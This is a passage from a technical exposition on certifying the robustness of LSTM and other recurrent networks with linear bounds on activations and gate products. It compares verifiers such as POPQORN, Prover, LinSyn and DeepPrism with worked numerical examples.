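D = 7·σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂)
```

The claim is true, since D is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it equals 0.334. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2. To bound D from below, a verifier needs a lower line for the first sigmoid and, because of the minus sign, an upper line for the second. It can use the smallest-area lines, which are CROWN's, or "endpoint lines", which are tangents at the ends of the range:

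```
smallest area:    0.204·x + 0.473  ≤  σ(x)  ≤  0.204·x + 0.527
endpoint lines:   0.105·x + 0.329  ≤  σ(x)  ≤  0.105·x + 0.671
```

The endpoint lines are more than six times as far apart. Zhang, Wu and colleagues nevertheless obtain these results:

| Lower line for the first sigmoid | Upper line for the second sigmoid | Lower bound on D |
|---|---|---|
| smallest area | smallest area | −0.079, no proof |
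| endpoint | endpoint | 0.177, proof |
| endpoint | smallest area | 0.307, proof |

(Without rounded coefficients, the first two bounds are −0.075 and 0.164, which leads to the same verdicts.)

The reason is where the worst input falls in each range. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the first pre-activation is −2, the end of its range. The endpoint line is exact there, while the smallest-area line is 0.055 too low, and the weight of 7 multiplies that error. The second pre-activation is 0, the middle of its range, where the smallest-area line is much better. Area measures the average error over the range, but the proof depends only on the error at the worst input.

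Most methods keep one upper and one lower line per neuron. Keeping several would avoid having to choose among them, but the verifier would then have to combine every line of one neuron with every line of the next, and the number of combinations grows exponentially from layer to layer.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared existing rules on 20 sigmoid networks, using 100 images for each. VeriNet, which minimises the area, had the largest average certified radius on 13 networks. DeepCert, which differs from it mainly in taking a tangent parallel to the chord, had the largest on the other seven. The two mostly differed by around 1%, so neither rule is clearly better.

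### The network-wide criterion

Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore define tightness by the output. A choice of lines for all neurons is "network-wise tightest" if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any output score. This is the right target, but finding such a choice requires optimising all the slopes together. Paulsen and Wang (*LinSyn*, 2022) call such a measure impractical to compute, so, like most others, they measure tightness at each neuron instead.

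The lines of one layer determine the ranges of the next, which makes the optimisation non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. With a single hidden layer, the ranges are fixed in advance, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues find the best lines by gradient descent.

For deeper networks they use a fixed rule. The upper line must be exact at u, the lower line must be exact at l, and among such lines the rule takes the ones with the smallest area. On a range such as −2 to 2 these are the endpoint lines above. They prove that this rule is network-wise tightest under two conditions:

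- In the first layer, each input has either only positive or only negative weights to the neurons.
- All weights in later layers are non-negative.

Under these conditions, raising an input moves every neuron in the same direction. All pre-activations therefore reach their minimum at the same corner of the input range and their maximum at the opposite corner. The rule's lines are exact at those values, so the bounds lose no precision.

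The conditions are restrictive because trained networks, including LSTMs, normally have weights of both signs. The theorem also applies to each score separately. A verifier that directly bounds the difference Fⱼ − Fₖ subtracts one row of output weights from another, which usually reintroduces negative weights. This happens in the example with D, where the best choice mixed the two kinds of line.

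The measured gains depend on whether the conditions hold. On networks trained with non-negative weights, the rule beat DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier every time. The average certified radius rose by up to 96% for sigmoid and up to 208% for tanh (from 0.0010 to 0.0032). The paper's headline figure of 251% refers to the standard deviation of the radii, not their average. These networks were about 90% accurate on handwritten digits but only about 40% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

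Among ordinary networks with weights of both signs, the rule gave larger radii than the others on all 11 convolutional networks, exceeding DeepCert's by 0.6% to 36%. On all nine fully connected networks, its radii were 5% to 12% smaller than those from DeepCert and VeriNet. The matrices in a recurrent cell are fully connected, so the second result is more relevant to LSTMs, although the experiments included none.

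Later in 2022, Wu's *DualApp* identified another source of looseness. The range from l to u is itself an overestimate, so lines that fit it well may fit poorly over the values that actually occur. DualApp estimates a narrower range by sampling or gradient descent and uses it to choose the lines. It still makes the lines valid on the full range, so an error in the estimate does not make the proof unsound. Wu reports improvements of up to 71% in the verification results.

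Other work has automated the design of bounds. LinSyn proposes lines from sampled points of any activation, checks them with the solver dReal and adjusts them if necessary, usually in under a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a language model to propose a general rule and an automatic prover to check it for every possible range at once, so the check doesn't have to be repeated during verification. Its worked example is HardSigmoid, which approximates the sigmoid with a straight line between −3 and 3 and constants outside that range. This approach saves expert labour and guards against mistakes, but a rule that passes the check does not necessarily give tighter bounds.

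### Rounding errors

Chords and tangents touch the curve, so a tiny rounding error can push a line across it. Rounding made the upper line for tanh given above, 0.5815·x + 0.199, invalid. At x = 0.77 the line is 0.6468, but tanh(0.77) is 0.6469. Rounding the intercept up to 0.2, instead of to the nearest thousandth, makes the line valid again.

Computers round values at around the seventh significant digit in single precision and the sixteenth in double precision. Recurrent weights can amplify this rounding error like other approximation errors. If the error doubles at each step, an error of 10⁻⁷ in an activation grows to about 10⁻⁵ after seven steps. If the computed lower bound on Fⱼ − Fₖ is positive but smaller than the amplified error, the verifier has not proved that Fⱼ > Fₖ.

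The usual standard for computer arithmetic requires sums and products to be rounded correctly and lets a program choose the rounding direction. It only recommends correct rounding for exponentials, so their error depends on the software library, and a verifier needs a guaranteed limit η on that error.

The slope needs no correction, because the verifier can treat whatever number k it has stored as exact. It then only has to make the intercept large enough. For an upper line on a range that crosses zero, the requirement is

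```
b_U  ≥  f(l) − k·l     and     b_U  ≥  f(d) − k·d
```

where d is the point on the concave side at which the curve has slope k. If that point lies beyond u, then u takes its place. A small error in d hardly matters, since f(x) − k·x is flat near its maximum. For tanh, an error of 10⁻⁶ in d changes the result by less than 10⁻¹². The verifier computes both right-hand sides, rounds them up and adds η. In single precision, with η = 10⁻⁷, the total margin is a few times 10⁻⁷, which is negligible next to a band 0.398 high. The lower line needs the same margin downwards.

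Singh and colleagues build protection against rounding errors into DeepZ. It stores every coefficient as a small interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds error terms because the order of additions affects a computed sum. In single precision, for example, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. They note that Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks, lacks this protection. On a ReLU digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin and up to 2.5 times as fast, so the protection need not make a verifier slow or imprecise.

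## Linear bounds for products of gates

The three gate products in an LSTM take two forms. The forget gate times the old cell state is σ(x)·y, where x is the gate's pre-activation and y is the cell state. The other two products have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). The same two forms cover the gate products in a GRU, because 1 − σ(x) equals σ(−x).

Each product is a function f of two variables, so its graph is a surface, and a linear bound on it is a plane:

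```
A_L·x + B_L·y + C_L  ≤  f(x, y)  ≤  A_U·x + B_U·y + C_U

for every x from l_x to u_x and every y from l_y to u_y
```

The planes have to be valid on a whole rectangle because the verifier keeps separate ranges for x and y and allows every combination. Fewer combinations occur in practice, since x and y both depend on the same frames. In the two-unit LSTM step from Ryou and colleagues, a single input determines both the output gate and the cell state, so the pairs that occur form a curve inside the rectangle.

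### The shape of the surfaces

The rules for a single sigmoid or tanh use chords and tangents, and they work because each half of the curve is either convex or concave. The product surfaces are less cooperative. For σ(x)·y, the second derivatives combine to

```
f_xx·f_yy − f_xy²  =  −( σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) )²  <  0
```

The Hessian determinant of σ(x)·y is negative at every point, so the surface bends upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a saddle. The function is therefore neither convex nor concave on any rectangle, and a tangent plane cuts through the surface instead of bounding it from above or below.

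For σ(x)·tanh(y), write s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y). The same combination of derivatives has the sign of

```
2t²·(2s − 1)  −  (1 − s)·(1 − t²)
```

If x is zero or negative, then s is at most 1/2 and the expression is negative, so the surface is again a saddle. If x is positive and y is far enough from zero, the expression is positive, and the surface is concave for positive y and convex for negative y. At s = 0.8, for example, the expression is positive when |y| exceeds about 0.40. Any rectangle that crosses y = 0 contains saddle points.

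The twist in these surfaces puts a floor under the distance between the two planes. Suppose the gate ranges from s₁ to s₂ and the other factor from v₁ to v₂. The height of a plane at the centre of the rectangle is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. The upper plane must clear the surface at the corners where both factors are low or both are high. The lower plane must stay under it at the other two corners. Subtracting the averages gives

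```
distance between the planes at the centre  ≥  (s₂ − s₁)·(v₂ − v₁) / 2
```

No method of fitting planes can make the gap between them smaller than this. If the gate varies by 0.1 and a tanh output by 0.2, the minimum gap is only 0.01. But if a forget gate ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the cell state from −3 to 3, the minimum gap is 0.6. It is zero when one factor is constant, as the old cell state is at the first time step.

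### One plane checked at its corners

The second unit in Ryou and colleagues' two-unit step makes a convenient example. As the input varies, the pre-activation x of the unit's output gate ranges from 0.4 to 1.6, and its cell state y ranges from about 0.2275 to 0.767. On this rectangle, the following plane is a lower bound:

```
0.04·x + 0.46·y + 0.01  ≤  σ(x)·tanh(y)
```

To prove that the plane is a lower bound, it is enough to check that it does not exceed the surface at the four corners of the rectangle. Both x and y are positive, so σ(x) is concave in x and tanh(y) is concave in y. The surface minus the plane is therefore concave in each variable separately. From any point of the rectangle, we can move left or right to an edge without increasing this difference, and then up or down along that edge to a corner, so the difference is smallest at a corner.

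| x | y | σ(x)·tanh(y) | Plane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2275 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.003 |
| 1.6 | 0.2275 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.767 | 0.386 | 0.379 | 0.007 |
| 1.6 | 0.767 | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.110 |

The smallest difference is 0.003, so the constant could rise from 0.010 to 0.013.

Ryou and colleagues give this plane for a cell state between −0.79 and 0.62. That range is presumably a mistake, since the cell state of this unit is never negative and reaches 0.767. The plane is not a lower bound on the printed range, because at x = 1.6 and y = −0.79 it gives −0.29, while the product is −0.55.

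### Bounding each factor separately

A verifier can avoid fitting planes to the product by reusing the bounds for single activations. It encloses s = σ(x) between two lines in x and t = tanh(y) between two lines in y, and then bounds the product s·t. For that last step there is a standard trick. Since s ≥ s₁ and t ≥ t₁, the product (s − s₁)·(t − t₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound that is linear in s and t, and the same idea with s₂ gives an upper bound:

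```
s·t  ≥  s₁·t + t₁·s − s₁·t₁
s·t  ≤  s₂·t + t₁·s − s₂·t₁
```

Replacing s and t by their own lines turns these into planes in x and y. On the example rectangle, the lower plane is 0.043x + 0.467y + 0.010, with coefficients rounded down. This is almost the same plane as before, so bounding the factors separately hardly loosens the lower bound, but it does loosen the upper one. The table gives the heights of the planes at the centre of the rectangle, where the surface is at 0.336.

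| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.134 | 0.537 | 0.403 |
| Each factor separately | 0.286 | 0.360 | 0.074 |
| Planes fitted to the product | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.053 |

(The floor for any pair of planes on this rectangle is 0.049. The fitted upper plane is 0.09x + 0.555y − 0.027.)

The asymmetry comes from the linear bounds on the factors. Both curves are concave here, so the lower bounds are chords, which are exact at the ends of each range. The upper bounds are tangents, which overshoot at the ends, and the product step adds more error.

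Linear bounds lose much more precision when the two factors depend on the same variable. Paulsen and Wang show this with the swish activation, x·σ(x), for x between −1.5 and 5.5. AutoLiRPA, a general verification framework that breaks functions into simple operations, gives the lower line −0.15x − 0.495. At x = 5.5 the line is at about −1.3, while swish is almost 5.5. Bounding σ(x) by lines discards some of the information that both factors rise together.

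Within a gate product, x and y are separate variables, so there is little such information to lose. Paulsen and Wang's own experiment supports this. They trained an LSTM with 64 units to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and perturbed the vector of the first word by up to 0.04 in each coordinate. AutoLiRPA certified 93% of the test inputs in 37 seconds. LinSyn, which fits planes to the whole product, certified 91% in 1,074 seconds. But when they replaced the sigmoid with log-log, a less common S-shaped function, AutoLiRPA certified 16% and LinSyn 82%, probably because AutoLiRPA had to assemble the new activation from several simpler operations.

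Separate bounding is therefore a reasonable default for standard LSTMs with small perturbations. But the experiment perturbed only one word, so it provides little evidence about cases where the rectangles are wide and the extra 0.02 at each product builds up.

### POPQORN: searching for planes

Ko and colleagues were the first to bound gate products with planes. They start by observing that suitable planes always exist. Since x and y have bounded ranges, their product has a maximum and a minimum, and horizontal planes at these two heights enclose the surface. These heights are the constants in the table above, which give valid but very loose bounds.

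The verifier POPQORN searches for better planes by optimising each plane's three coefficients with gradient descent, subject to a constraint. This is difficult because the constraint must hold at every point of the rectangle. Ryou and colleagues count six unknowns for a single lower plane on σ(x)·tanh(y): the three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point in the rectangle, and a multiplier that enforces the constraint. They object that the search is slow and is not guaranteed to converge or to find the best plane.

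The search also has to be run many times. The 672 products in an LSTM with 32 units and seven steps need up to 1,344 planes, and the binary search for the certified radius needs a new set for each value of ε. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 inputs to LSTMs with four frames, and a day for LSTMs with 14 frames.

### Prover: fitting to samples, then shifting

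Prover, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, replaces the search with two easier steps. It first fits a plane that is good but possibly invalid, then shifts it just enough to make it valid.

For the first step, Prover picks 100 random points (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the rectangle. For a lower plane it solves

```
minimise     Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − (A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C) )
subject to   A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C  ≤  f(xᵢ, yᵢ)       for every i
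```

The values f(xᵢ, yᵢ) are known numbers, so this is a linear program with three unknowns, and standard solvers find its exact optimum quickly. The sum approximates the volume between the plane and the surface. As the number of samples grows, the solution approaches the plane that minimizes this volume.

The constraints hold only at the samples, so the plane may rise above the surface between them. Prover therefore computes the smallest value Δ of the difference

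```
F(x, y)  =  f(x, y) − (A·x + B·y + C)
```

over the whole rectangle and replaces C by C + Δ. If the plane was too high somewhere, Δ is negative and the plane moves down until it just touches the surface. The upper plane needs the same correction in the other direction.

#### The shift for σ(x)·tanh(y)

A smooth function on a closed rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both derivatives are zero. With s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y), the derivatives of F are

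```
∂F/∂x  =  s·(1 − s)·t − A
∂F/∂y  =  s·(1 − t²) − B
```

On the two edges where x is constant, s is a known number. Setting ∂F/∂y to zero gives

```
t  =  ± √(1 − B/s)
```

On the two edges where y is constant, t is known. Setting ∂F/∂x to zero gives a quadratic equation in s:

```
s·(1 − s)  =  A/t       so       s  =  ( 1 ± √(1 − 4A/t) ) / 2
```

In the interior, both derivatives must be zero. The first gives t = A/(s·(1 − s)). Substituting this into the second and multiplying by s·(1 − s)² gives

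```
s²·(1 − s)² − A²  =  B·s·(1 − s)²
```

Expanding and collecting terms leaves a quartic equation in s alone:

```
s⁴ − (2 + B)·s³ + (1 + 2B)·s² − B·s − A²  =  0
```

For each real root, Prover recovers t from the formula above and checks that the point lies inside the rectangle. There are never many such points. The quartic can also be written as

```
s·(s − B)·(1 − s)²  =  A²
```

If B is below 1, the left side rises to a single peak and then falls wherever it is positive between s = 0 and s = 1, so it equals A² at most twice. If B is 1 or more, the left side is never positive in that interval. There are therefore at most two interior candidates, apart from the degenerate case A = 0, where t = 0 and s = B. The four corners and up to eight points on the edges bring the total to at most 14 evaluations of F, and Δ is the smallest of these values.

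Suppose the linear program returns the plane −0.11x + 0.34y − 0.115 for x from 0.5 to 3 and y from −2 to −0.5. The quartic has two roots between 0 and 1, s ≈ 0.43 and s ≈ 0.83. The gate ranges from 0.62 to 0.95, so only the larger root is in range. It gives t ≈ −0.767, which corresponds to x ≈ 1.56 and y ≈ −1.01. There the surface is at −0.634 and the plane is at −0.631, so the plane is too high by 0.003. The corners and edges show no larger violation, so lowering the constant to −0.118 makes the plane a valid lower bound.

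#### The shift for σ(x)·y

The other product is simpler. Its difference G from a plane has the derivatives

```
∂G/∂x  =  s·(1 − s)·y − A
∂G/∂y  =  s − B
```

Subtracting a plane from σ(x)·y doesn't change its second derivatives, so the difference G has the same saddle shape everywhere. Ryou and colleagues use this to show that G has no minimum or maximum at an interior point, even where both of its partial derivatives are zero.

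A more direct argument uses the fact that G is linear in y for any given x, so its smallest value is at one end of the range of y. The minimum over the rectangle therefore lies on one of the two edges where y is constant. On these edges, the only candidates are the corners and the solutions of s·(1 − s) = A/y, so finding the minimum takes at most eight evaluations of G.

These formulas make Prover much faster than POPQORN. Ryou and colleagues compared the two on ten digit images, using an LSTM with 32 units and seven frames. They perturbed one frame at a time. For the first frame, which is the slowest case, Prover with one plane on each side took 65 seconds per image and POPQORN took 2,160. Prover also certified larger perturbations at every frame. These results suggest that POPQORN's gradient search finds worse planes than Prover's linear program, as well as taking longer, although ten images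 are a small sample.

### LinSyn and DiffRNN: checking planes with a solver

Prover's shift depends on the derivatives of sigmoid and tanh, so a network with a different gate function needs a new derivation. For some functions, the equations have no convenient solution. Paulsen and Wang designed LinSyn to need only the function's definition.

LinSyn also fits its plane by linear programming, with constraints at points sampled on an even grid. Its objective, however, is computed exactly rather than estimated from samples, because the volume under a plane over a rectangle is the rectangle's area times the plane's height at the centre, which is linear in the plane's coefficients.

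To make an upper plane valid, LinSyn then proceeds as follows:

1. A numerical minimiser looks for the point where the plane is furthest below the surface. It usually finds the size of the violation to within 10⁻⁸, but it can get stuck in a local minimum.
2. LinSyn raises the plane by that amount, plus a safety margin of 10⁻⁶ and twice the solver's tolerance δ, which is 10⁻⁷.
3. The solver dReal checks whether any point of the rectangle could still violate the bound. If it cannot rule this out, LinSyn raises the plane by another 10⁻⁶ and asks again.

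The minimiser may therefore be wrong without affecting soundness, which depends only on dReal's final answer. The margins barely reduce precision, since they are tens of thousands of times smaller than the distance between the planes in the example above. The drawback of this approach is a longer running time.

In a separate comparison on the film-review LSTM with standard gates, LinSyn certified 90% of the inputs in 1,074 seconds, and POPQORN certified 93% in 1,517 seconds. LinSyn, a general method, thus certified nearly as many inputs as POPQORN, whose planes were designed for this one architecture. LinSyn also certified 64% of the inputs for an LSTM with hard tanh, a piecewise-linear version of tanh. AutoLiRPA could not process that network without further engineering.

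*DiffRNN* (2020) also uses dReal to confirm that its linear approximations are sound, but it tries to prove that two recurrent networks with similar structure always give nearly the same output. This is useful after someone has compressed a network, for example. The paper reports results 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN's on average and a running time 60% better. Some of the gain probably comes from analysing the two networks together, since a verifier for single networks has to bound the two outputs independently and compare the results. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the planes.

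### DeepPrism: volume and surface area

Prover fits its upper and lower planes in two separate linear programs. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this ignores the relationship between the planes. Their verifier, DeepPrism, fits both in one program. The planes U and L and the four vertical walls over the rectangle's edges enclose a box with a slanted top and bottom, the prism of the title.

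The volume of the prism is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. Minimising it is not a new criterion, because Prover's objective approaches the same quantity as the number of samples grows. What DeepPrism adds is a preference for a small surface area. Among prisms with the same volume, those with flatter tops and bottoms have less surface. The exact area contains square roots, so Lin and colleagues replace it with the differences in height between each plane's corners and its centre:

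```
height  =  U(centre) − L(centre)

sum     =  Σ |U(corner) − U(centre)|  +  Σ |L(corner) − L(centre)|
           (each Σ runs over the four corners)

minimise   α·height + (1 − α)·sum          with α = 0.674
```

The example rectangle shows why a second criterion can help. Two lower planes have practically the same height at the centre, and both are valid:

```
0.043·x + 0.467·y + 0.010
0.125·x + 0.650·y − 0.163
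```

The flatter plane is nearly exact at the corner where x and y are smallest, and the steeper plane is nearly exact where they are largest. Volume alone does not distinguish them. Preferring the flatter plane plausibly helps later in the proof, when the verifier replaces x and y by their own bounds, because smaller coefficients pass on less of the error in those bounds. But the steeper plane is better if the worst input lies near the corner where x and y are largest. Verifiers that combine several planes per product can use both.

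#### What the objective does as printed

Each term in the formula and each constraint involves only U or only L, so the program splits into separate problems for the upper and lower planes. Solving them together may save time but cannot change the result.

The formula selects constant bounds whenever the weight α is below 2/3. Suppose the upper plane rises by p across the rectangle in the x direction and by q in the y direction, and let m be the larger of |p| and |q|. The absolute differences in height between its four corners and its centre then add up to 2m. For a horizontal plane these differences are zero, but the plane must sit at the height of the surface's highest point. A tilted plane must also clear that point, so its centre can be lower by at most m. Tilting therefore reduces the objective by at most α·m but adds 2·(1 − α)·m to it, which is a net increase when α is below 2/3. The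 same argument applies to the lower plane.

The chosen value of 0.674 is just above this threshold. On the example rectangle, it gives a lower plane with a height of 0.186 at the centre, although 0.286 is possible. Such flat planes seem unlikely to produce tighter proofs.

The paper's introduction instead describes the second term as the highest value of the upper plane minus the lowest value of the lower plane. With that version, any α strictly between 0 and 1 selects the good plane 0.043x + 0.467y + 0.010 in the example. The experiments may have used something closer to this description than to the printed formula, so it is worth checking the published code before reimplementing the method.

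#### Results with one plane on each side

Lin and colleagues tested DeepPrism on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, with every frame perturbed by up to ε = 0.012 in the ℓ∞ norm. They compared it with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a 2023 verifier based on a variant of zonotopes. Each method used one upper and one lower plane per product, and a proof that took more than 120 seconds counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

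| Frames | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism certified the most images on every network and took slightly longer than Prover (1.79 seconds against 1.47 on the smallest). The improvement was largest where Prover certified few images. With seven frames instead of four, the share of images Prover certified fell from 45% to 14%, while DeepPrism still certified over half.

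The figures for Prover seem credible. Ryou and colleagues certified 39% in their own experiments, compared with 49% here, on a network with four frames, 32 units and two layers at the slightly larger ε = 0.013.

Lin and colleagues tuned the weight α by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one that gave the highest average lower bound on the margin between the correct class and its rivals. They do not state which inputs or networks they used. If they included the test images, DeepPrism had an advantage over methods that had not been tuned on them. Tuning a single number on about 100 images is unlikely to explain a difference of 38 percentage points, but it could explain a difference of two or three.

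That matters for the other tasks, where the gains are smaller. On recordings of spoken digits, DeepPrism certified 88% and Prover 86% when the perturbation was 90 decibels quieter than the signal, and 72% and 70% at 80 decibels. On a harder set of spoken commands, the two were at 46% and 44% at 100 decibels and level at 14% at 90. For film reviews, DeepPrism led by 84% to 77% at ε = 0.05 and by 59% to 48% at 0.07, but only by 28% to 27% at 0.09. (RNN-Guard's percentages for spoken digits and film reviews are identical wherever the two tables overlap, which suggests a copying error, so they are left out here.)

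The improvement is large only for the digit images, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why it is so much smaller for speech. One possible reason is that a speech classifier first converts the recording with squares and logarithms, whose linear bounds lose precision that better planes inside the LSTM cannot recover.

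## Carrying the bounds through the time steps

Each line or plane bounds a single operation, but a robustness proof needs a bound on the output scores in terms of the input frames. Up to T copies of the cell lie between a frame and the scores.

The simplest way to connect them is interval arithmetic. The verifier computes the range of every hidden unit after step 1, uses those ranges to compute the ranges after step 2, and so on to the end. This ignores the fact that units reading the same frame move together. Suppose two units after step 1 equal tanh(x) and tanh(0.8x), with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and step 2 uses their difference. The units reach ±0.462 and ±0.380, so interval arithmetic allows a difference of 0.842, although the true difference never exceeds 0.083. Linear bounds come much closer because both are written in terms of x:

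```
tanh(x)      ≤  0.94·x + 0.01
tanh(0.8·x)  ≥  0.768·x − 0.0054
difference   ≤  0.172·x + 0.0154  ≤  0.1014
```

### Back-substitution for two steps

POPQORN, the verifier by Ko and colleagues, applies this idea to a whole sequence by working backwards from the scores. In a plain network with two steps, the pre-activations are yₜ = W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b, and one output score is S = v·h₂ + d. We assume for now that the verifier already has a range for every pre-activation, so each tanh has an upper and a lower line.

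To bound S from above, the verifier looks at the sign of each coefficient in v. If the coefficient is positive, it replaces that unit's tanh by the upper line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Collecting the coefficients times the slopes in a row p₂, and the coefficients times the intercepts in a number q₂, gives

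```
S  ≤  p₂·y₂ + q₂ + d
```

Substituting the definition of y₂ separates the second frame from the earlier state:

```
S  ≤  (p₂W)·x₂ + (p₂U)·h₁ + p₂·b + q₂ + d
```

The term for x₂ is now finished. The row p₂U multiplies h₁ just as v multiplied h₂, so the verifier repeats the procedure, this time choosing lines by the signs in p₂U. The result is

```
S  ≤  (p₁W)·x₁ + (p₂W)·x₂ + (p₁U)·h₀ + (p₁ + p₂)·b + q₁ + q₂ + d
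```

The right-hand side is linear in the frames, with one term per frame, and everything else in it is constant. A longer sequence requires more rounds but no other change.

What remains is to maximise this expression over all allowed perturbations. Each frame moves independently by at most ε, so the verifier can maximise each term separately. Hölder's inequality states that a·δ ≤ ‖a‖_q·‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Frame t can therefore add at most

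```
ε·‖pₜW‖_q
```

to its unperturbed value. For the ℓ∞ norm, ‖·‖_q is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and for the ℓ₂ norm it is their Euclidean length. Some allowed perturbation always reaches this maximum, so the Hölder step loses no precision, and all the looseness comes from the lines. Frames can also have different allowances. Setting ε to zero for every frame but one gives a certified radius for that frame alone.

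The tanh version of the earlier one-unit network, hₜ = tanh(xₜ − hₜ₋₁) with h₀ = 0, shows the choice of lines at work. Both frames range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the aim is an upper bound on h₂:

```
upper line at step 2:   h₂ ≤ 0.82·(x₂ − h₁) + 0.053
h₁ has coefficient −0.82, so use its lower line:   h₁ ≥ 0.94·x₁ − 0.01
after substitution:     h₂ ≤ 0.82·x₂ − 0.771·x₁ + 0.062
largest value:          0.5·(0.82 + 0.771) + 0.062  ≈  0.858
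```

The true maximum is 0.745, which interval arithmetic finds exactly in this example. Each frame enters the formula only once, so interval arithmetic has no dependence between terms to ignore. The lines give a looser bound because they overshoot at the ends of their ranges. Neither method is always tighter, so a verifier can compute both bounds and keep the better one.

The verifier computes a lower bound on S in the same way, with the two lines swapped. This needs a separate backward pass because different lines lead to different coefficients at the earlier steps. The verifier can also bound the difference between two scores directly, as Ryou and colleagues do in Prover, by starting from the difference between two rows of V. With ten classes, this more precise check takes nine passes, one fewer than bounding the scores separately, which takes one pass for the correct class and one for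 each of its nine rivals.

### What changes for an LSTM

In an LSTM, the backward pass goes through the gate products in reverse order:

```
h₂                   →   output-gate pre-activation, c₂
c₂                   →   pre-activations of forget gate, input gate and candidate, and c₁
all pre-activations  →   x₂, h₁
```

The hidden state h₂ is the product of the output gate and tanh(c₂). The sign of each coefficient on h₂ determines whether an upper or lower plane replaces h₂, and that plane is a linear function of the output gate's pre-activation and c₂. The cell state c₂ is the sum of two products, and the sign of its coefficient determines which plane replaces each product. All four pre-activations are weighted sums of x₂ and h₁, so substituting them gives one finished term for frame 2 and one row of coefficients on h₁.

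Unlike in a plain network, a second row of coefficients remains, on the old cell state c₁. The verifier carries both rows to step 1, where the planes for h₁ put further coefficients on c₁. It can add these to the existing ones before choosing the next planes. If the two contributions for a unit are 0.3 and −0.5, the total is −0.2, so the verifier uses lower planes. At the start of the sequence, the rows multiply the fixed vectors h₀ and c₀, and the Hölder step is the same as before.

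A GRU has no separate cell state, so only one row is carried back through the time steps. Its candidate state adds a product of the reset gate and the old state, which requires one more substitution in each step.

### Ranges for every step

The derivation assumed that the pre-activation ranges were known. The verifier has to compute them in order from the first step to the last, because the lines at each step depend on that step's ranges, which in turn depend on the lines at all earlier steps. For step 1, the ranges follow directly from the input. For step 5, the verifier treats each pre-activation like an output score and substitutes back through steps 4, 3, 2 and 1.

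A sequence of T steps thus needs T such passes, one per step, and each is longer than the one before. If every pass through one copy of the cell counts as one substitution, the total is

```
1 + 2 + … + T  =  T·(T + 1)/2
```

This comes to 10 substitutions for 4 steps, 28 for 7, 105 for 14 and 5,050 for 100. The final bound on the scores adds T more. In an LSTM with 32 units, each pass for the ranges carries 320 rows of coefficients, because each unit needs an upper and a lower bound on four pre-activations and one cell state.

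The published running times roughly fit this count. POPQORN's time for 1,000 digit images rose by a factor of six, from about four hours with 4 frames to a day with 14. That is plausible, since it lies between the growth in the number of planes to fit (a factor of 3.5) and in the number of substitutions (10.5). Prover's time with planes optimised for each input rose by a factor of 2.2, from 14.5 seconds with 4 frames to 32.1 with 7. This is also between the growth in planes (1.75) and in substitutions (2.8).

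A verifier could save most of this work by carrying only interval ranges forward and substituting back once, from the scores. The ranges would not capture shared dependence between units, as in the first example of this section, so every line fitted to them would be looser.

### Searching for the certified radius

All these ranges, lines and planes are computed for one value of ε, so Ko and colleagues find the certified radius by binary search. The search ends after a set number of rounds, or when the interval that still contains the answer is narrow enough. Narrowing the interval from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes ten rounds.

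Each round of the search repeats the entire computation, including every plane. This probably explains why, for an LSTM with 32 units and seven frames, Prover took about 32 seconds for a proof with optimised planes at a fixed ε but 348 seconds per image in the experiment that searched for the radius. The second time is about eleven times the first, roughly what ten or so rounds would take, although the search perturbed one frame and the fixed-ε experiment perturbed all seven.

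The search can also target one rival class at a time. The smallest resulting radius is the radius against all classes. A radius is valid as long as the proof succeeded at that value of ε, even if the verifier fails at a smaller value.

### How error accumulates

Every activation and every gate product adds some error, because the line or plane is not the curve. The recurrent weights then carry this error into all later steps. In a model with a single unit, let eₜ be the possible error after step t, let a be the factor by which one step multiplies old error, and let every step add 0.05:

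```
eₜ  =  a·eₜ₋₁ + 0.05        with e₀ = 0
```

| Steps | a = 0.8 | a = 1.0 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 2.96 |

With a = 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.25, however long the sequence. With a = 1.2, it reaches 2.96 after 14 steps, which is too large to be useful because a tanh output spans at most 2.

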